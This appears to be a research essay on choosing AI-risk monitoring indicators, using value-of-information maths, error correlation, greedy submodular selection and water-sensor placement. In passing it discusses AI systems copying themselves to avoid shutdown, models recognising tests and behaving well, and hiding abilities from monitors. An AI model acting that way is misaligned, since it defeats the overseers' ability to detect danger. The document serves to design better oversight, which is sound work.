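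The sceptics' median forecast moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate may not have caused that fall, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably does not explain the gap between their forecasts. *Risk Analysis* later published a peer-reviewed account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

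The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on 33 of them. The best convergent crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations of danger, while years of progress without one would reassure the concerned group. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

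Two people who agree about what an event would mean, but disagree about whether it will happen, could settle their whole dispute by learning whether it happens. This is an exception to the Forecasting Research Institute's argument that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to find one question that would close much of the gap, because if it existed they would already disagree less. In the debate about AI risk, people seem to disagree more about what events would mean than about whether they will happen. In the institute's earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI developments and still disagreed about extinction.

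Several popular indicators did poorly in the collaboration, including near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability. One indicator that did well for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. A survey could track this cheaply, but the peers would first need other evidence to change their minds. The project did not ask how people would respond to the answers to several questions at once, so adding up its scores for single questions does not give the value of a set of questions.

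### When belief change and decision value disagree

Suppose the precaution in the safeguard example costs 60 instead of 20. As with a cost of 50, the monitor would go ahead even after an alarm, so the decision value falls from 4.6 to 0. The indicator still removes 35% of the entropy, because the prior and the error rates are the same.

The two measures can also rank indicators differently. The table compares the safeguard indicator with the more easily triggered one from the previous section, which has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 30%.

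| Indicator | Entropy removed | Value if precaution costs 4 | If it costs 20 | If it costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard indicator | 35% | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0 |
| More easily triggered indicator | 27% | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0 |

If its precaution is very cheap, a monitor should buy the indicator that removes less entropy, because that indicator misses fewer dangerous models and its extra false alarms cost little.

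The best argument for measuring belief change is that an indicator can have many users, most of them unknown to whoever pays for it. Mathematics gives this argument some support. Let an unprotected danger cost 1 and a precaution cost t, and let V(t) be the indicator's decision value to a user with that precaution. Then, with entropy in natural logarithms,

expected fall in entropy = ∫₀¹ V(t) / (t(1 − t)) dt

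In the safeguard example, both sides equal 0.113 nats (0.163 bits). The entropy measure is therefore a weighted sum of decision values across users with every possible cost of precaution. The indicator benefits users whose precaution costs between 2.4% and 47% of the harm, but not a user whose precaution costs 60%.

The formula also shows an assumption about who the users are. It gives a weight of 4 to a user whose precaution costs half as much as the danger and about 101 to one whose precaution costs 1% as much, and it treats the danger as equally costly to everyone. A public institute with a broad readership might accept those weights for a first screening of indicators or for [choosing benchmarks](#), but a safety team deciding whether to delay one release has no reason to use them.

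Measuring belief change also leaves out when an answer arrives and what can still be done about it. The highest-scoring event in the conditional-trees study is one in which AI has already killed more than a million people. Learning that would change forecasts of extinction, but a monitor wants indicators that can be observed while those deaths are still preventable. The score does not include the price of answering a question either, so a funder cannot tell from it whether a cheap question with a low score is a better buy than an expensive one with a high score.

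Another difficulty is that people react to warnings. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study asked why experts thought extinction more likely after a warning event, when it might push governments to act. The institute replied that the sample was very small and that the experts might expect little reaction to that kind of event. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group would have lowered its forecast after a series of escalating disasters, mostly because it expected society to respond.

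This matters for the score because a good response to a warning can hide the warning's value. Suppose a forecaster in the safeguard example predicts whether the loss will happen, knowing that the monitor takes the precaution after every alarm. The chance of a loss is then 2% overall, zero after an alarm and 2.4% otherwise. The indicator removes only about 4% of the entropy about whether a loss will happen, although it is still worth 4.6 to the monitor. If the forecaster instead predicts whether the model is dangerous, the indicator again removes 35% of the entropy.

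Both senses of "value of information" normally start from a single probability, which may poorly describe what people know about AI. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, gives the example of a die with a star on one known face and possibly on three others, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. CSET recommends reporting both ends of such a range, which it calls belief and plausibility. Inspecting a hidden face would narrow the range, even if it barely changed the estimate of someone who had started with a single probability in the middle.

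## What a second measurement of the same thing adds

The calculations so far value one indicator at a time. A monitor who already has one indicator must decide whether to buy a redundant measurement, another indicator of something the portfolio already measures. Its marginal value, the amount it adds to the value of the portfolio, depends largely on how likely it is to be wrong when the first indicator is wrong.

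### Reruns, replications and different methods

A rerun gives the same test to the same model again. It averages out chance variation, such as randomness in the model's answers, but leaves any other fault in the test unchanged. In an independent replication, another team builds and runs the test from the same description, so the first team's mistakes in building or running it do not carry over. A different method measures the same quantity in another way, such as a trial with people instead of a list of questions, and can avoid faults in the original test's design.

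The agent leaderboard discarded its customer-service runs because the scaffold contained examples from the test. A rerun would have had the same fault, while a second team writing its own scaffold would probably have avoided it. Replication by a second team would not help, though, if the model recognised the design as a test and behaved well for both teams.

Error correlation measures how closely two indicators' errors move together, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Suppose luck accounts for 20% of the variance of an indicator's error, the team's set-up for 30% and the design for 50%. A rerun shares the set-up and the design, so its error correlation with the first run is 0.8. A replication shares only the design, so its correlation is 0.5. A method that shares no sources of error with the first has a correlation of 0.

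Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, calculate how much a shared source matters in a simple example. The chance of a storm is initially 50%. A friend then predicts one, relying on a weather report that is right 80% of the time. This raises the chance to 68%, rather than 80%, because the friend is not fully reliable either. A second friend's prediction raises it to 82% if the two relied on different reports, but only to 76% if they relied on the same one. The chance cannot exceed 80% however many friends repeat the same report.

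Sources can also depend on each other because they confer or share a background. An institute that sees a developer's results before publishing its own may be influenced by them, and evaluators with the same training may overlook the same problem. Pilditch and colleagues stress that these forms of dependence can produce the same correlation in one set of results but behave differently in the next.

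### The equivalent number of independent sources

Suppose n indicators estimate the same quantity. Each has an error of variance σ², and every pair has error correlation r. The variance of their average is

Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m independent indicators would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent indicators that would do as well:

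m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, m approaches 1/r. So at r = 0.5, averaging any number of indicators gives no more precision than averaging two independent ones. Averaging reduces the error specific to each indicator but not the error they share, which has variance rσ².

| Indicators bought | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
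| No limit | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem for normally distributed errors and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, summarise the result by saying that an expert whose errors correlate with those of the existing panel usually adds very little. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) finds the same pattern in averages of real forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, where accuracy improves with the number of forecasters, but by rapidly shrinking amounts. It explains this using only the average size of the errors and their average dependence.

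The buyer with $40,000 can use the formula to choose between running fifty agents once and running twenty-five agents twice. If reruns have an error correlation of 0.8, the second run reduces the error variance of an agent's score by only 10%, a small gain for leaving twenty-five agents untested. Reruns are more useful if the buyer only wants to rank the agents. A fault that raises every agent's score equally does not affect the ranking, so luck, which reruns average out, makes up more of the remaining error.

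A buyer rarely knows r, but one with no data can ask people to estimate it. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six ways of getting such an estimate and found that simply asking for the correlation was the most accurate.

### Several indicators in the safeguard example

Precision matters only because it can improve a decision, and the value of the decision can grow much less smoothly than precision does. Suppose the monitor in the safeguard example can buy several indicators with the same error rates as the first, whose errors are independent given the model's true state. The table shows the best rule for each number of indicators.

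| Indicators | Alarms needed for the precaution | Dangerous models caught | False alarms | Value | Added by the last indicator | Net value at 0.9 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 10% | 4.60 | 4.60 | 3.70 |
| 2 | 2 | 64% | 1% | 4.94 | 0.34 | 3.14 |
| 3 | 2 | 90% | 3% | 6.66 | 1.72 | 3.96 |
| 4 | 2 | 97% | 5% | 6.84 | 0.18 | 3.24 |

The second indicator adds little because two readings can tie. If one indicator raises an alarm and the other doesn't, the chance of danger is 16.5%, just below the 20% at which the precaution becomes worthwhile. The monitor therefore acts only when both indicators raise an alarm, which avoids most false alarms but misses more dangerous models. A third reading breaks the tie, so it adds five times as much as the second.

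If each indicator costs 0.9, a monitor who judges each addition separately would stop after one, because the second adds only 0.34, even though buying three would have been better. The same mistake is possible at any price between 0.34 and 1.03.

A quantity is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that an item never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. Krause and Guestrin (2014) prove in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that decision value is not submodular in general. In their example, a person must label an object as one of two equally likely types. A correct label earns 1, a wrong one loses 3, and leaving the object unlabelled earns 0. Each available reading is right three times in four. With one reading, labelling earns 3/4 − 3 × 1/4 = 0 on average, so the reading is worthless. Two readings agree 5/8 of the time, and when they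 agree, they are right 90% of the time, so the pair is worth 3/8.

They explain that people may need several observations before they are convinced to change their action. Extra readings never reduce the value, but a later reading can add more than an earlier one. This matters for greedy selection, which repeatedly adds the item with the largest gain, because its best-known performance guarantee requires submodularity.

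In the safeguard example, each indicator reduces entropy by less than the one before. One indicator removes 35% of the monitor's uncertainty, two remove 57%, three remove 72% and four remove 81%. A funder who used entropy to choose the portfolio would not see that the second indicator was nearly useless for this decision and the third was not.

### Scores instead of alarms, and buying in stages

Much of the irregularity comes from reducing each result to an alarm or no alarm. Suppose each indicator produces a score, with normally distributed errors that have the same spread for dangerous and harmless models, and that the 80% and 10% figures come from applying a cut-off to that score. A monitor who averages the scores and then chooses the best cut-off gains 4.67 from the first indicator, 1.77 from the second, 0.78 from the third and 0.38 from the fourth. Each indicator now adds less than the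 one before. The second is worth five times as much as it was with alarms alone, so anyone paying for a duplicate should insist on receiving the scores.

The monitor can also wait for one reading before paying for the next. In one such plan, the monitor buys a second indicator only if the first raises an alarm, and a third only if the second is silent. It takes the precaution if two indicators raise an alarm. This plan is worth 5.80 before indicator costs and uses 1.27 indicators per model on average, so at 0.9 each its net value is 4.66, higher than any row of the table. However, the results must arrive quickly. A human study that takes months may have to start before the benchmark result is in, and the monitor then has to choose the whole set in advance.

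### Why a little information can be worth nothing

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in a related 1984 result that, under conditions that look mild, the first small amount of information has no value. If more information does have value, the returns must therefore increase over some range.

The safeguard example shows why. Suppose the false-alarm rate stays at 10% while sensitivity rises from 10%, where an alarm is equally likely for dangerous and harmless models. Until sensitivity reaches 22.5%, the chance of danger stays below 20% even after an alarm, so the monitor ignores the alarm and the indicator is worth nothing. Above that point, every ten percentage points of sensitivity add 0.8 to the indicator's value. A funder who splits a budget among many weak tests could therefore end up with several that are each too weak to change any decision.

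*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) sets out the conditions behind the result. The readings must become informative gradually, and a small amount of information must change the decision-maker's action only slightly, if at all. Under these conditions, buyers will not buy small amounts of information, and a small change in price can move them from buying nothing to buying a lot.

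The conditions fail when the monitor is undecided. If the precaution costs 10, the two actions are equally good before the reading, so any improvement in sensitivity above 10% has value. The conditions also fail if a reading can be conclusive, even rarely. An indicator that never raises a false alarm is worth 0.08 even if it catches only 1% of dangerous models.

Whitmeyer (2024) argues in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that the result depends on how one measures the amount of information and who chooses its form. Suppose the measure is the expected fall in entropy. If the buyer gets the most useful indicator of a given size, each additional amount of information is worth no more than the last, and the first small amount is worth something. If the buyer gets the least useful indicator of that size, the first small amount is almost always worthless. For example,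 an indicator with a sensitivity of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 10% removes about 0.006 bits of entropy and is worth nothing to the monitor. An indicator that catches 1.7% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm removes about the same amount and is worth 0.14. A small budget may therefore be better spent on searching for rare but unmistakable evidence than on a weak general test.

Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, prove that when there are finitely many states and actions, the value of one more independent reading eventually shrinks exponentially. In the safeguard example, perfect information is worth 8 and the first four indicators provide 6.84, so later ones can add at most 1.16 in total. The fifth still adds 0.54, three times as much as the fourth.

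### When the indicators share errors

The table's figures are for independent errors. If the second indicator instead copies the first on half of all models, chosen at random, and the monitor cannot tell which half, the error correlation is 0.5. The monitor still needs two alarms, and the second indicator's contribution falls from 0.34 to 0.17 because it adds nothing when it copies the first.

With graded scores and an error correlation of 0.5, the second indicator adds 0.77 instead of 1.77. No number of further indicators can raise the total above 6.44, the value of two independent scores. This illustrates Clemen and Winkler's finding that the value of dependent sources can level off well below the value of perfect information.

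The formula for the equivalent number does not hold for every kind of dependence. Suppose a common fault makes every indicator give the same reading on half of all models, and the indicators' errors are independent on the other half. Every pair again has an error correlation of 0.5, but three such alarms are worth 5.63, more than the 4.94 from two independent alarms. This is because any disagreement between the readings proves that the common fault is absent, and the monitor can then trust the majority. It is therefore worth finding out why two indicators make the same mistakes, as well as how often.

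Ignoring the dependence can be expensive. INSEAD Knowledge describes a comparison of methods for deciding how much stock to order, in which allowing for the correlation between experts' forecasts raised expected profit, by more than 20% in some cases.

### Other reasons to duplicate

A second indicator can also serve as a spare. A monitor may lose an indicator because its questions leak, a company withdraws access or all the leading systems reach the top score. Suppose each indicator has a 20% chance of being lost before it is needed, and the monitor will know if it is. One indicator is then worth 3.68. A second with independent errors adds 0.95 if the two losses are unrelated, compared with 0.34 when neither can be lost. Even a copy with identical errors adds 0.74 if the losses are unrelated. But if one event would destroy both indicators, a second with independent errors adds only 0.27,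 so a spare set of questions should not be stored or published with the original.

A duplicate can also check figures from someone with an interest in the result. Suppose a developer runs the safeguard indicator on its own models and conceals half of the alarms. Its reports are worth 2.30 to the monitor, half the usual value. If an outside institute reruns the same test, the value returns to 4.60. The rerun adds 2.30 by correcting the reporting, although the reasoning about correlation would give it no value because it repeats every error in the test. If the chance of a check is enough to keep the developer honest, testing a random quarter of models could secure the same gain at a quarter of the cost. The checks would then never find a discrepancy, and a funder could easily mistake that for a reason to stop them.

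This argument holds only if there is a real possibility of concealment or careless reporting, and if outsiders have enough access to repeat the test. They lack that access for OpenAI's published perplexity values.

The last reason to take a second measurement is to learn how reliable the indicator is. Pilditch and colleagues describe Bovens and Hartmann's finding that, contrary to common belief, varied evidence is not always better. Two agreeing results from different devices usually provide more support than two from one device. But when a device's reliability is in doubt, agreement between its repeated results also suggests that it is not just producing noise.

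A variant of the safeguard example shows both effects. A new test either works perfectly or raises alarms at random on 10% of its runs. If the monitor thinks there is a 20% chance that it works, one reading is worth 0.80. A rerun adds 0.72, while a separately built test with the same 20% chance of working adds only 0.29. If the chance is 80% for both tests, the rerun adds 0.18 and the separate test adds 0.83. Reruns are therefore most useful when a test is new. They expose only faults that vary from run to run, so they will not reveal that a test is consistently wrong.

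A monitor can estimate the size of run-to-run error by repeating only some runs. Running 25 agents twice gives the error's standard deviation with a standard error of about 14%, after which the monitor can return to single runs. Sensitivity and false-alarm rates are harder to estimate, because the monitor may never learn which models were dangerous. Two indicators that each either raise an alarm or do not provide three independent frequencies, but there are five unknowns: the share of dangerous models and two error rates for each indicator. Three such indicators provide seven frequencies for seven unknowns, so the monitor can in principle estimate them all. The estimates still depend on the indicators' errors being independent and on having tested a fair number of dangerous models.

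### Duplicating or measuring something new

The alternative to a duplicate is often an indicator of a different danger. If that danger has the same prior and stakes and its own precaution, the new indicator adds the full 4.60. The values can be added, unlike in Howard's bidding example, because the two decisions are separate.

The table shows how small the stakes in the other danger would have to be, relative to those in the first, for a duplicate at the same price to be the better purchase. "Stakes" means both the harm and the cost of the precaution. The probabilities stay the same.

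| Duplicate | What it adds | Better than a new indicator if the other danger's stakes are below |
|---|---|---|
| Second independent alarm | 0.34 | 7% |
| Second indicator, when each has a 20% chance of being lost | 0.95 | 26% |
| Third independent alarm, when two can tie | 1.72 | 37% |
| Second independent score, averaged with the first | 1.77 | 38% |
| Outside rerun, when a developer conceals half its alarms | 2.30 | 50% |

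Monitoring budgets should usually cover a comparable unmeasured danger before paying for a second measurement of another one. A second measurement is better when one decision has much higher stakes than the others, especially if the existing readings often leave that decision close to its threshold or come from the company under scrutiny. It is also better when nobody would act on a reading from the new indicator. With the same losses as in the safeguard example, a second alarm for the first danger is worth more than a first alarm for a danger whose prior probability is below about 3.5%.

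The choice may instead be between repeating a test and using another method to assess the same danger. *Combining Forecasts* (2020) compares this to a murder investigation with a limited budget, which could pay for one thorough DNA test or for many smaller inquiries into weapons, alibis and motives. In such cases, people usually combine different kinds of evidence.

A less accurate second method can add more than a rerun of the first if the two methods fail for different reasons. A rerun whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the original's raises the precision of the estimate (one divided by the error variance) by 11%. A cruder method whose typical error is twice as large raises it by 25% if its errors are independent of the first method's. If the error correlation is 0.5, the cruder method adds nothing, because the best weighted average of the two gives it a weight of zero. A funder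 considering a cheap alternative method should therefore ask whether it shares the first method's weaknesses before asking how accurate it is.

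## Choosing a set of sensors under a budget

Twenty candidate indicators can form about a million portfolios, too many to compare by hand. Engineers who protect city water supplies face a much larger version of this problem. A contaminant sensor costs roughly $14,000 (Krause, 2012, *Submodular Optimization in Computational Sustainability*), and a city's network has thousands of pipe junctions where one could be installed. The methods that engineers and computer scientists developed for choosing among these junctions are the best-tested guide to choosing a set of measurements that work well together.

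### The Battle of the Water Sensor Networks

Concern about deliberate poisoning of water supplies rose sharply after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In August 2006, a symposium in Cincinnati held a sensor-placement contest, which Ostfeld, Uber and colleagues describe in *The Battle of the Water Sensor Networks (BWSN)*. Fifteen research groups and practising engineers submitted designs for two real but disguised water networks, one with 126 junctions and 168 pipes and the other with 12,523 junctions and 14,822 pipes. Teams had to place five sensors and then twenty.

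In the standard simulated attack, an attacker injects a contaminant at one junction for two hours, with every junction and starting time equally likely. The sensors instantly detect any trace that reaches them, and the utility immediately stops further exposure. In three variants, the injection lasts ten hours, the utility takes three hours to respond, or the attacker injects at two junctions at once.

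The organisers measured the average time to detection, the number of people affected and the amount of contaminated water consumed before detection, and the share of attacks detected. The share detected trades off against the other three measures, because sensors near the centre of a network catch large spills quickly, while sensors further out catch more of the small ones, but slowly. The table shows four of the designs with twenty sensors on the larger network.

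| Team | Average time to detection | People affected before detection | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia National Laboratories | 540 minutes | 548 | 36.6% |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 665 minutes | 699 | 39.7% |
| Bentley Systems | 850 minutes | 1,353 | 42.0% |
| Trachtman, an engineer using judgement | 913 minutes | 1,555 | 21.7% |

One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. None of the first three designs dominates another, but each dominates the fourth. The organisers named no winner because several designs were usually undominated. Instead, they made 30 comparisons, pairing the share of attacks detected with each of the other three measures in ten settings, and counted how often each team had an undominated design. The Carnegie Mellon team, led by Andreas Krause, had the highest count, 26, and the Sandia team had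 21. The "24% better performance" reported in Krause's slides is the difference between these counts, not a 24% increase in the number of people kept safe.

The contest's first three measures ignored attacks that no sensor detected, so a design could look fast by catching only the easy ones. With five sensors on the smaller network, one design detected 24% of attacks in an average of 391 minutes, and another detected 80% in an average of 1,068 minutes. Judging AI monitoring indicators by how early they caught dangers, without counting the ones they missed, would have the same flaw.

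### Detection coverage and diminishing returns

Krause, Leskovec and colleagues (2008), in *Efficient Sensor Placement Optimization for Securing Large Water Distribution Networks*, avoid this flaw by counting an undetected attack at its full loss. They give each attack scenario i a probability P(i) and a loss that grows with the time until detection. The score of a set of sensors A is the expected loss that it prevents:

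R(A) = Σ P(i) × [loss from i without detection − loss from i with detection at time T(A, i)]

The sum runs over all scenarios, and T(A, i) is the time at which the first sensor in A detects scenario i.

This score is submodular (it has diminishing returns) because an extra sensor helps only in scenarios where it is faster than every sensor already in place. A larger set is at least as fast in every scenario, so an extra sensor improves it less.

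The simplest case is detection coverage, where timing doesn't matter and the score is the number of equally likely scenarios that at least one sensor detects. Suppose there are twelve scenarios and three possible sensors.

| Sensor | Scenarios it detects | Gain as the first sensor | Gain after Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 to 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Centre | 3 to 10 | 8 | – |
| South | 7 to 12 | 6 | 2 |

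### Greedy selection step by step

Suppose the budget pays for two sensors. Greedy selection first picks the sensor with the largest gain on its own, which is Centre, with 8 scenarios detected. It then recalculates the other gains with Centre in place. North and South each add 2, so it picks either one, and the pair detects 10 scenarios. The best pair is North and South, which detects all 12. Greedy selection misses this pair because it never removes a sensor it has already picked.

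When all sensors cost the same, this kind of loss has a limit. Let the best set of k sensors have a score of OPT. At any stage, adding all k of those sensors to the current set would raise its score to at least OPT. Because of diminishing returns, their separate gains must add up to at least the remaining gap, so at least one of them would close 1/k of it. Greedy selection takes the largest gain available, so each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k steps,

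R(greedy set) ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] × OPT

The guarantee is 75% of the best score for two sensors, 67% for five and 64% for twenty. As the number of sensors grows, it approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012) proves that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger constant share for problems of this kind unless P equals NP, which is widely believed to be false.

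The guarantee applies to the loss prevented and is much weaker for the loss that remains. If the best set would cut an expected loss from 100 to 5, a set that prevents 63% as much loss would leave about 40, eight times what the best set leaves.

A buyer can often get a tighter guarantee after making the selection. Because returns diminish, the best set of k sensors can beat the current score by at most the sum of the k largest gains from adding a single remaining sensor. In the example, the greedy pair scores 10 and the only remaining sensor, South, would add 2, so no pair can score above 12. The greedy pair therefore has at least 83% of the best score. The same check works for a set chosen by intuition.

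All of these guarantees require diminishing returns. Decision value can lack them, as the third alarm in the previous section showed, and so can entropy reduction. In Krause and Guestrin's example, the question is whether two fair coins match. Seeing one coin reveals nothing about the answer, but seeing both settles it. Greedy selection would assign no gain to either coin and so might never choose the pair. A monitor could face the same problem when checking whether a model is hiding an ability, if its scores on a disguised test and an obvious one are informative only when compared. Krause and Guestrin prove that entropy reduction does have diminishing returns when the sensors' readings are independent given the true state.

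### Results on the water networks

For the larger network, Krause and colleagues simulated an attack at every junction for every five-minute interval in a day, about 3.6 million scenarios. The simulations would have taken one computer 170 days, but 20 desktop machines finished them in about nine. The full results would have filled 47 terabytes. The method needs only the detection times and losses, which fitted into 16 gigabytes.

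Diminishing returns also reduce the calculation needed to choose sensors. A sensor's gain cannot increase as the set grows, so its last calculated gain is an upper limit on its current gain. If sensors are ranked by their last calculated gains and the top sensor stays ahead after its gain is recalculated, it can be chosen without recalculating the others. In one study, this made choosing 20 sensors about 30 times faster and reduced the time to under an hour.

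On the smaller network, an exact method confirmed that greedy selection found the fastest-detecting set for every size up to six sensors. Ten sensors chosen this way cut the expected number of people affected from 900 to 91, and the team proved that no ten sensors could bring it below about 74. Greedy selection therefore did much better than its 63% guarantee.

Simple rules of thumb did badly. On the larger network, placing sensors at the junctions with the most people was not significantly better than placing them at random, even when the aim was to reduce the number of people affected. On a third network, a real one with more than 21,000 junctions, it took 21 randomly placed sensors to match the score of five chosen greedily. A funder who ranks indicators one at a time by the importance of their subject uses a similar rule of thumb, because the ranking doesn't account for what the other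 indicators already detect.

The choice of objective also mattered less than the contest table might suggest, because a compromise design came close to the best result on two objectives at once. With 20 sensors on the larger network, a design meant only to protect people cut the number affected by 83% and detected 34% of attacks. A design meant only to detect attacks cut the number affected by 50% and detected 45%. The compromise cut the number affected by 78% and detected 42%. A monitor with two aims, such as preventing harm and keeping the public informed, may likewise find that one portfolio serves both fairly well.

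### When indicators have different prices

AI indicators vary far more in price than water sensors do. Greedy selection can adjust for this by buying whatever adds the most value per unit of cost, but this rule can fail badly. Suppose a monitor has a budget of 10 and two candidates, a benchmark worth 2 that costs 1 and a human study worth 10 that costs 10. Greedy selection buys the benchmark first because it offers 2 per unit of cost and the study offers only 1. The remaining 9 can't pay for the study, so the monitor ends up with a value of 2 instead of 10. If the benchmark were worth 0.2 and cost 0.1, the monitor would end up with 0.2. The rule can deliver an arbitrarily small share of the best possible value.

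The standard fix is to compare the greedy set with the most valuable single item that the budget can buy, and take the better of the two, which in this example is the study. An older argument shows that this rule always achieves at least about 32% of the best value. When greedy selection first reaches an item from the best set that no longer fits, the items chosen so far and that item together exceed the budget and are worth at least 63% of the best value. Either the chosen items or the item that doesn't fit must therefore be worth at least half of that, or 31.6% of the best value.

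The true figure is higher, but it took decades to establish. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint*, fixed a gap in the original proof of an often-cited 39% guarantee and raised the guarantee to 40.5%. Kulik, Schwartz and Shachnai (2021), in *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy*, showed that the guarantee could not exceed 42.945%. Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026), in *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β*, give a partly computer-assisted proof that the exact figure is about 42.944%.

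The worst case for greedy selection looks a lot like an AI monitoring budget. In monitoring terms, the best portfolio consists of two human studies that each cost 46% of the budget and a cheaper indicator that costs the other 8%. There are also many tiny benchmarks, each of which duplicates a small part of what these three would reveal, at slightly better value for money. Greedy selection buys the tiny benchmarks and then the indicator, which leaves too little money for either study. It achieves 43% of the best portfolio's value and leaves nearly 46% of the budget unspent.

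Baliga and colleagues recommend that when the item with the best ratio doesn't fit, the buyer skip it and continue down the list, because stopping there lowers the guarantee to 36%. A better method is to take the set at every stage of the greedy selection, add the most valuable single item that still fits, and keep the best of the resulting sets. This guarantees 50%. Greedy selection alone also has a stronger guarantee when no item takes up much of the budget, reaching 59% if nothing costs more than a tenth of it.

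Krause and Guestrin describe a slower method that restores the full 63% by trying every possible starting set of three items. But a monitor with a short list of candidates can check every portfolio, which finds the best affordable set whether or not returns diminish. With 20 indicators, this takes about 17 minutes at a millisecond per portfolio. With 40, it would take 35 years, so greedy methods become necessary. For most monitoring budgets, working out what each portfolio is worth is therefore harder than the search.

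### Preparing for the worst case

Averaging over scenarios is the wrong way to score a set of sensors if an opponent can see where they are and attack somewhere else. The alternative is to score the set by the scenario in which it prevents the least loss. This worst-case score doesn't have diminishing returns, and greedy selection can fail on it.

Suppose an attacker can use either of two routes. Sensor A prevents a loss of 100 on the first route and nothing on the second, sensor B does the reverse, and sensor C prevents a loss of 10 on both. The budget pays for two sensors. Only C raises the worst-case saving by itself, so greedy selection buys C first. The worst-case saving then stays at 10 whether it adds A or B. Buying A and B would have saved 100 on either route.

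Krause and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the loss prevented in each scenario, R, with 1 − exp(−R/θ), and then maximising the average as before. The transformed score rises steeply at first and then levels off, so greedy selection gives more weight to the scenarios that are doing worst. If θ is 50 in the example, A and B score 0.43 each and C scores 0.18, so greedy selection picks A and then B. The result depends on θ. If θ were 10, A and B would score 0.50 each and C would score 0.63, so greedy selection would start with C again.

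On the larger water network, detecting every possible attack would have taken more than 2,000 sensors, because most attacks reach only a few junctions. The team therefore considered only attacks that affect at least 500 junctions, and 23 sensors could detect all of them. Placing sensors to maximise the average score left the worst-case score at zero, even with 50 sensors. Placing them to maximise the worst-case score raised it to 40% with 23 sensors and 60% with 50, and lowered the average score only slightly.

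AI monitors face opponents of this kind when people who plan to misuse a model know which abilities the public tests cover, or when a model behaves well on tests that it recognises. The water results suggest that a monitor can guard against them with little loss of average performance if it first decides which harms are too small to count. Secrecy also helps. Krause and colleagues withheld the real 21,000-junction network's sensor locations for security reasons, and a monitor could likewise keep part of its portfolio unpublished.

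### Sensors that fail or misreport

*Sensor placement for fault location identification in water networks* (2015) notes that most early work on water sensors assumed the sensors were perfect. Krause and colleagues relax this assumption by averaging the score over all the combinations of sensors that might be working. This average still has diminishing returns, so greedy selection keeps its guarantee.

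Overlapping sensors are more attractive when sensors can fail. In the example with twelve scenarios, North and South together detect 12 if both work, while Centre and North detect 10. If each sensor independently has a 25% chance of failing, North and South detect 9 on average, and Centre and North detect 8.25. At a 50% chance of failure, each pair detects 6 on average, and above that the overlapping pair, Centre and North, is better. An AI indicator with a sensitivity of 80% is like a sensor that fails 20% of the time.

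To reduce computation, Krause and colleagues suggest considering only the cases in which at most one sensor fails. With 20 sensors, those cases have a combined probability of 98% if the failure rate is 1%, but only 7% if it is 20%, so the shortcut would be useless for typical AI indicators. It also assumes that sensors fail independently, whereas many indicators could fail together if a model learns to recognise tests.

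A coverage score doesn't account for false alarms, so it never falls when the buyer adds a sensor. In the safeguard example, suppose the monitor takes the precaution whenever any indicator raises an alarm, and that the indicators' errors are independent. One indicator is worth 4.6, two are worth 4.3 and five are worth 0.6. Six are worse than none, because together they raise a false alarm for 47% of harmless models. Greedy selection on coverage would still buy more. Ostfeld and colleagues list false alarms and missed detections among the problems the contest left open.

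In *Resilient Sensor Placement for Fault Localization in Water Distribution Networks*, Perelman, Abbas and colleagues (2017) consider sensors that can report anything, whether because of worn hardware, faulty software or a cyberattack. They look for sets of sensors that can still locate a burst pipe when up to a fixed number of them are wrong, which requires several sensors to cover each event. A majority vote can tolerate e wrong sensors only if at least 2e + 1 cover the event, so it needs three sensors to tolerate one wrong sensor and five to tolerate two.

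### What the method needs and what AI monitoring can supply

Sensor placement requires a list of scenarios, the probability of each, the chance or time of detection by each possible sensor, and the resulting loss. The water engineers calculated detection times and losses with EPANET, a simulator from the US Environmental Protection Agency. AI monitoring has no comparable simulator, so a monitor would have to obtain each input another way.

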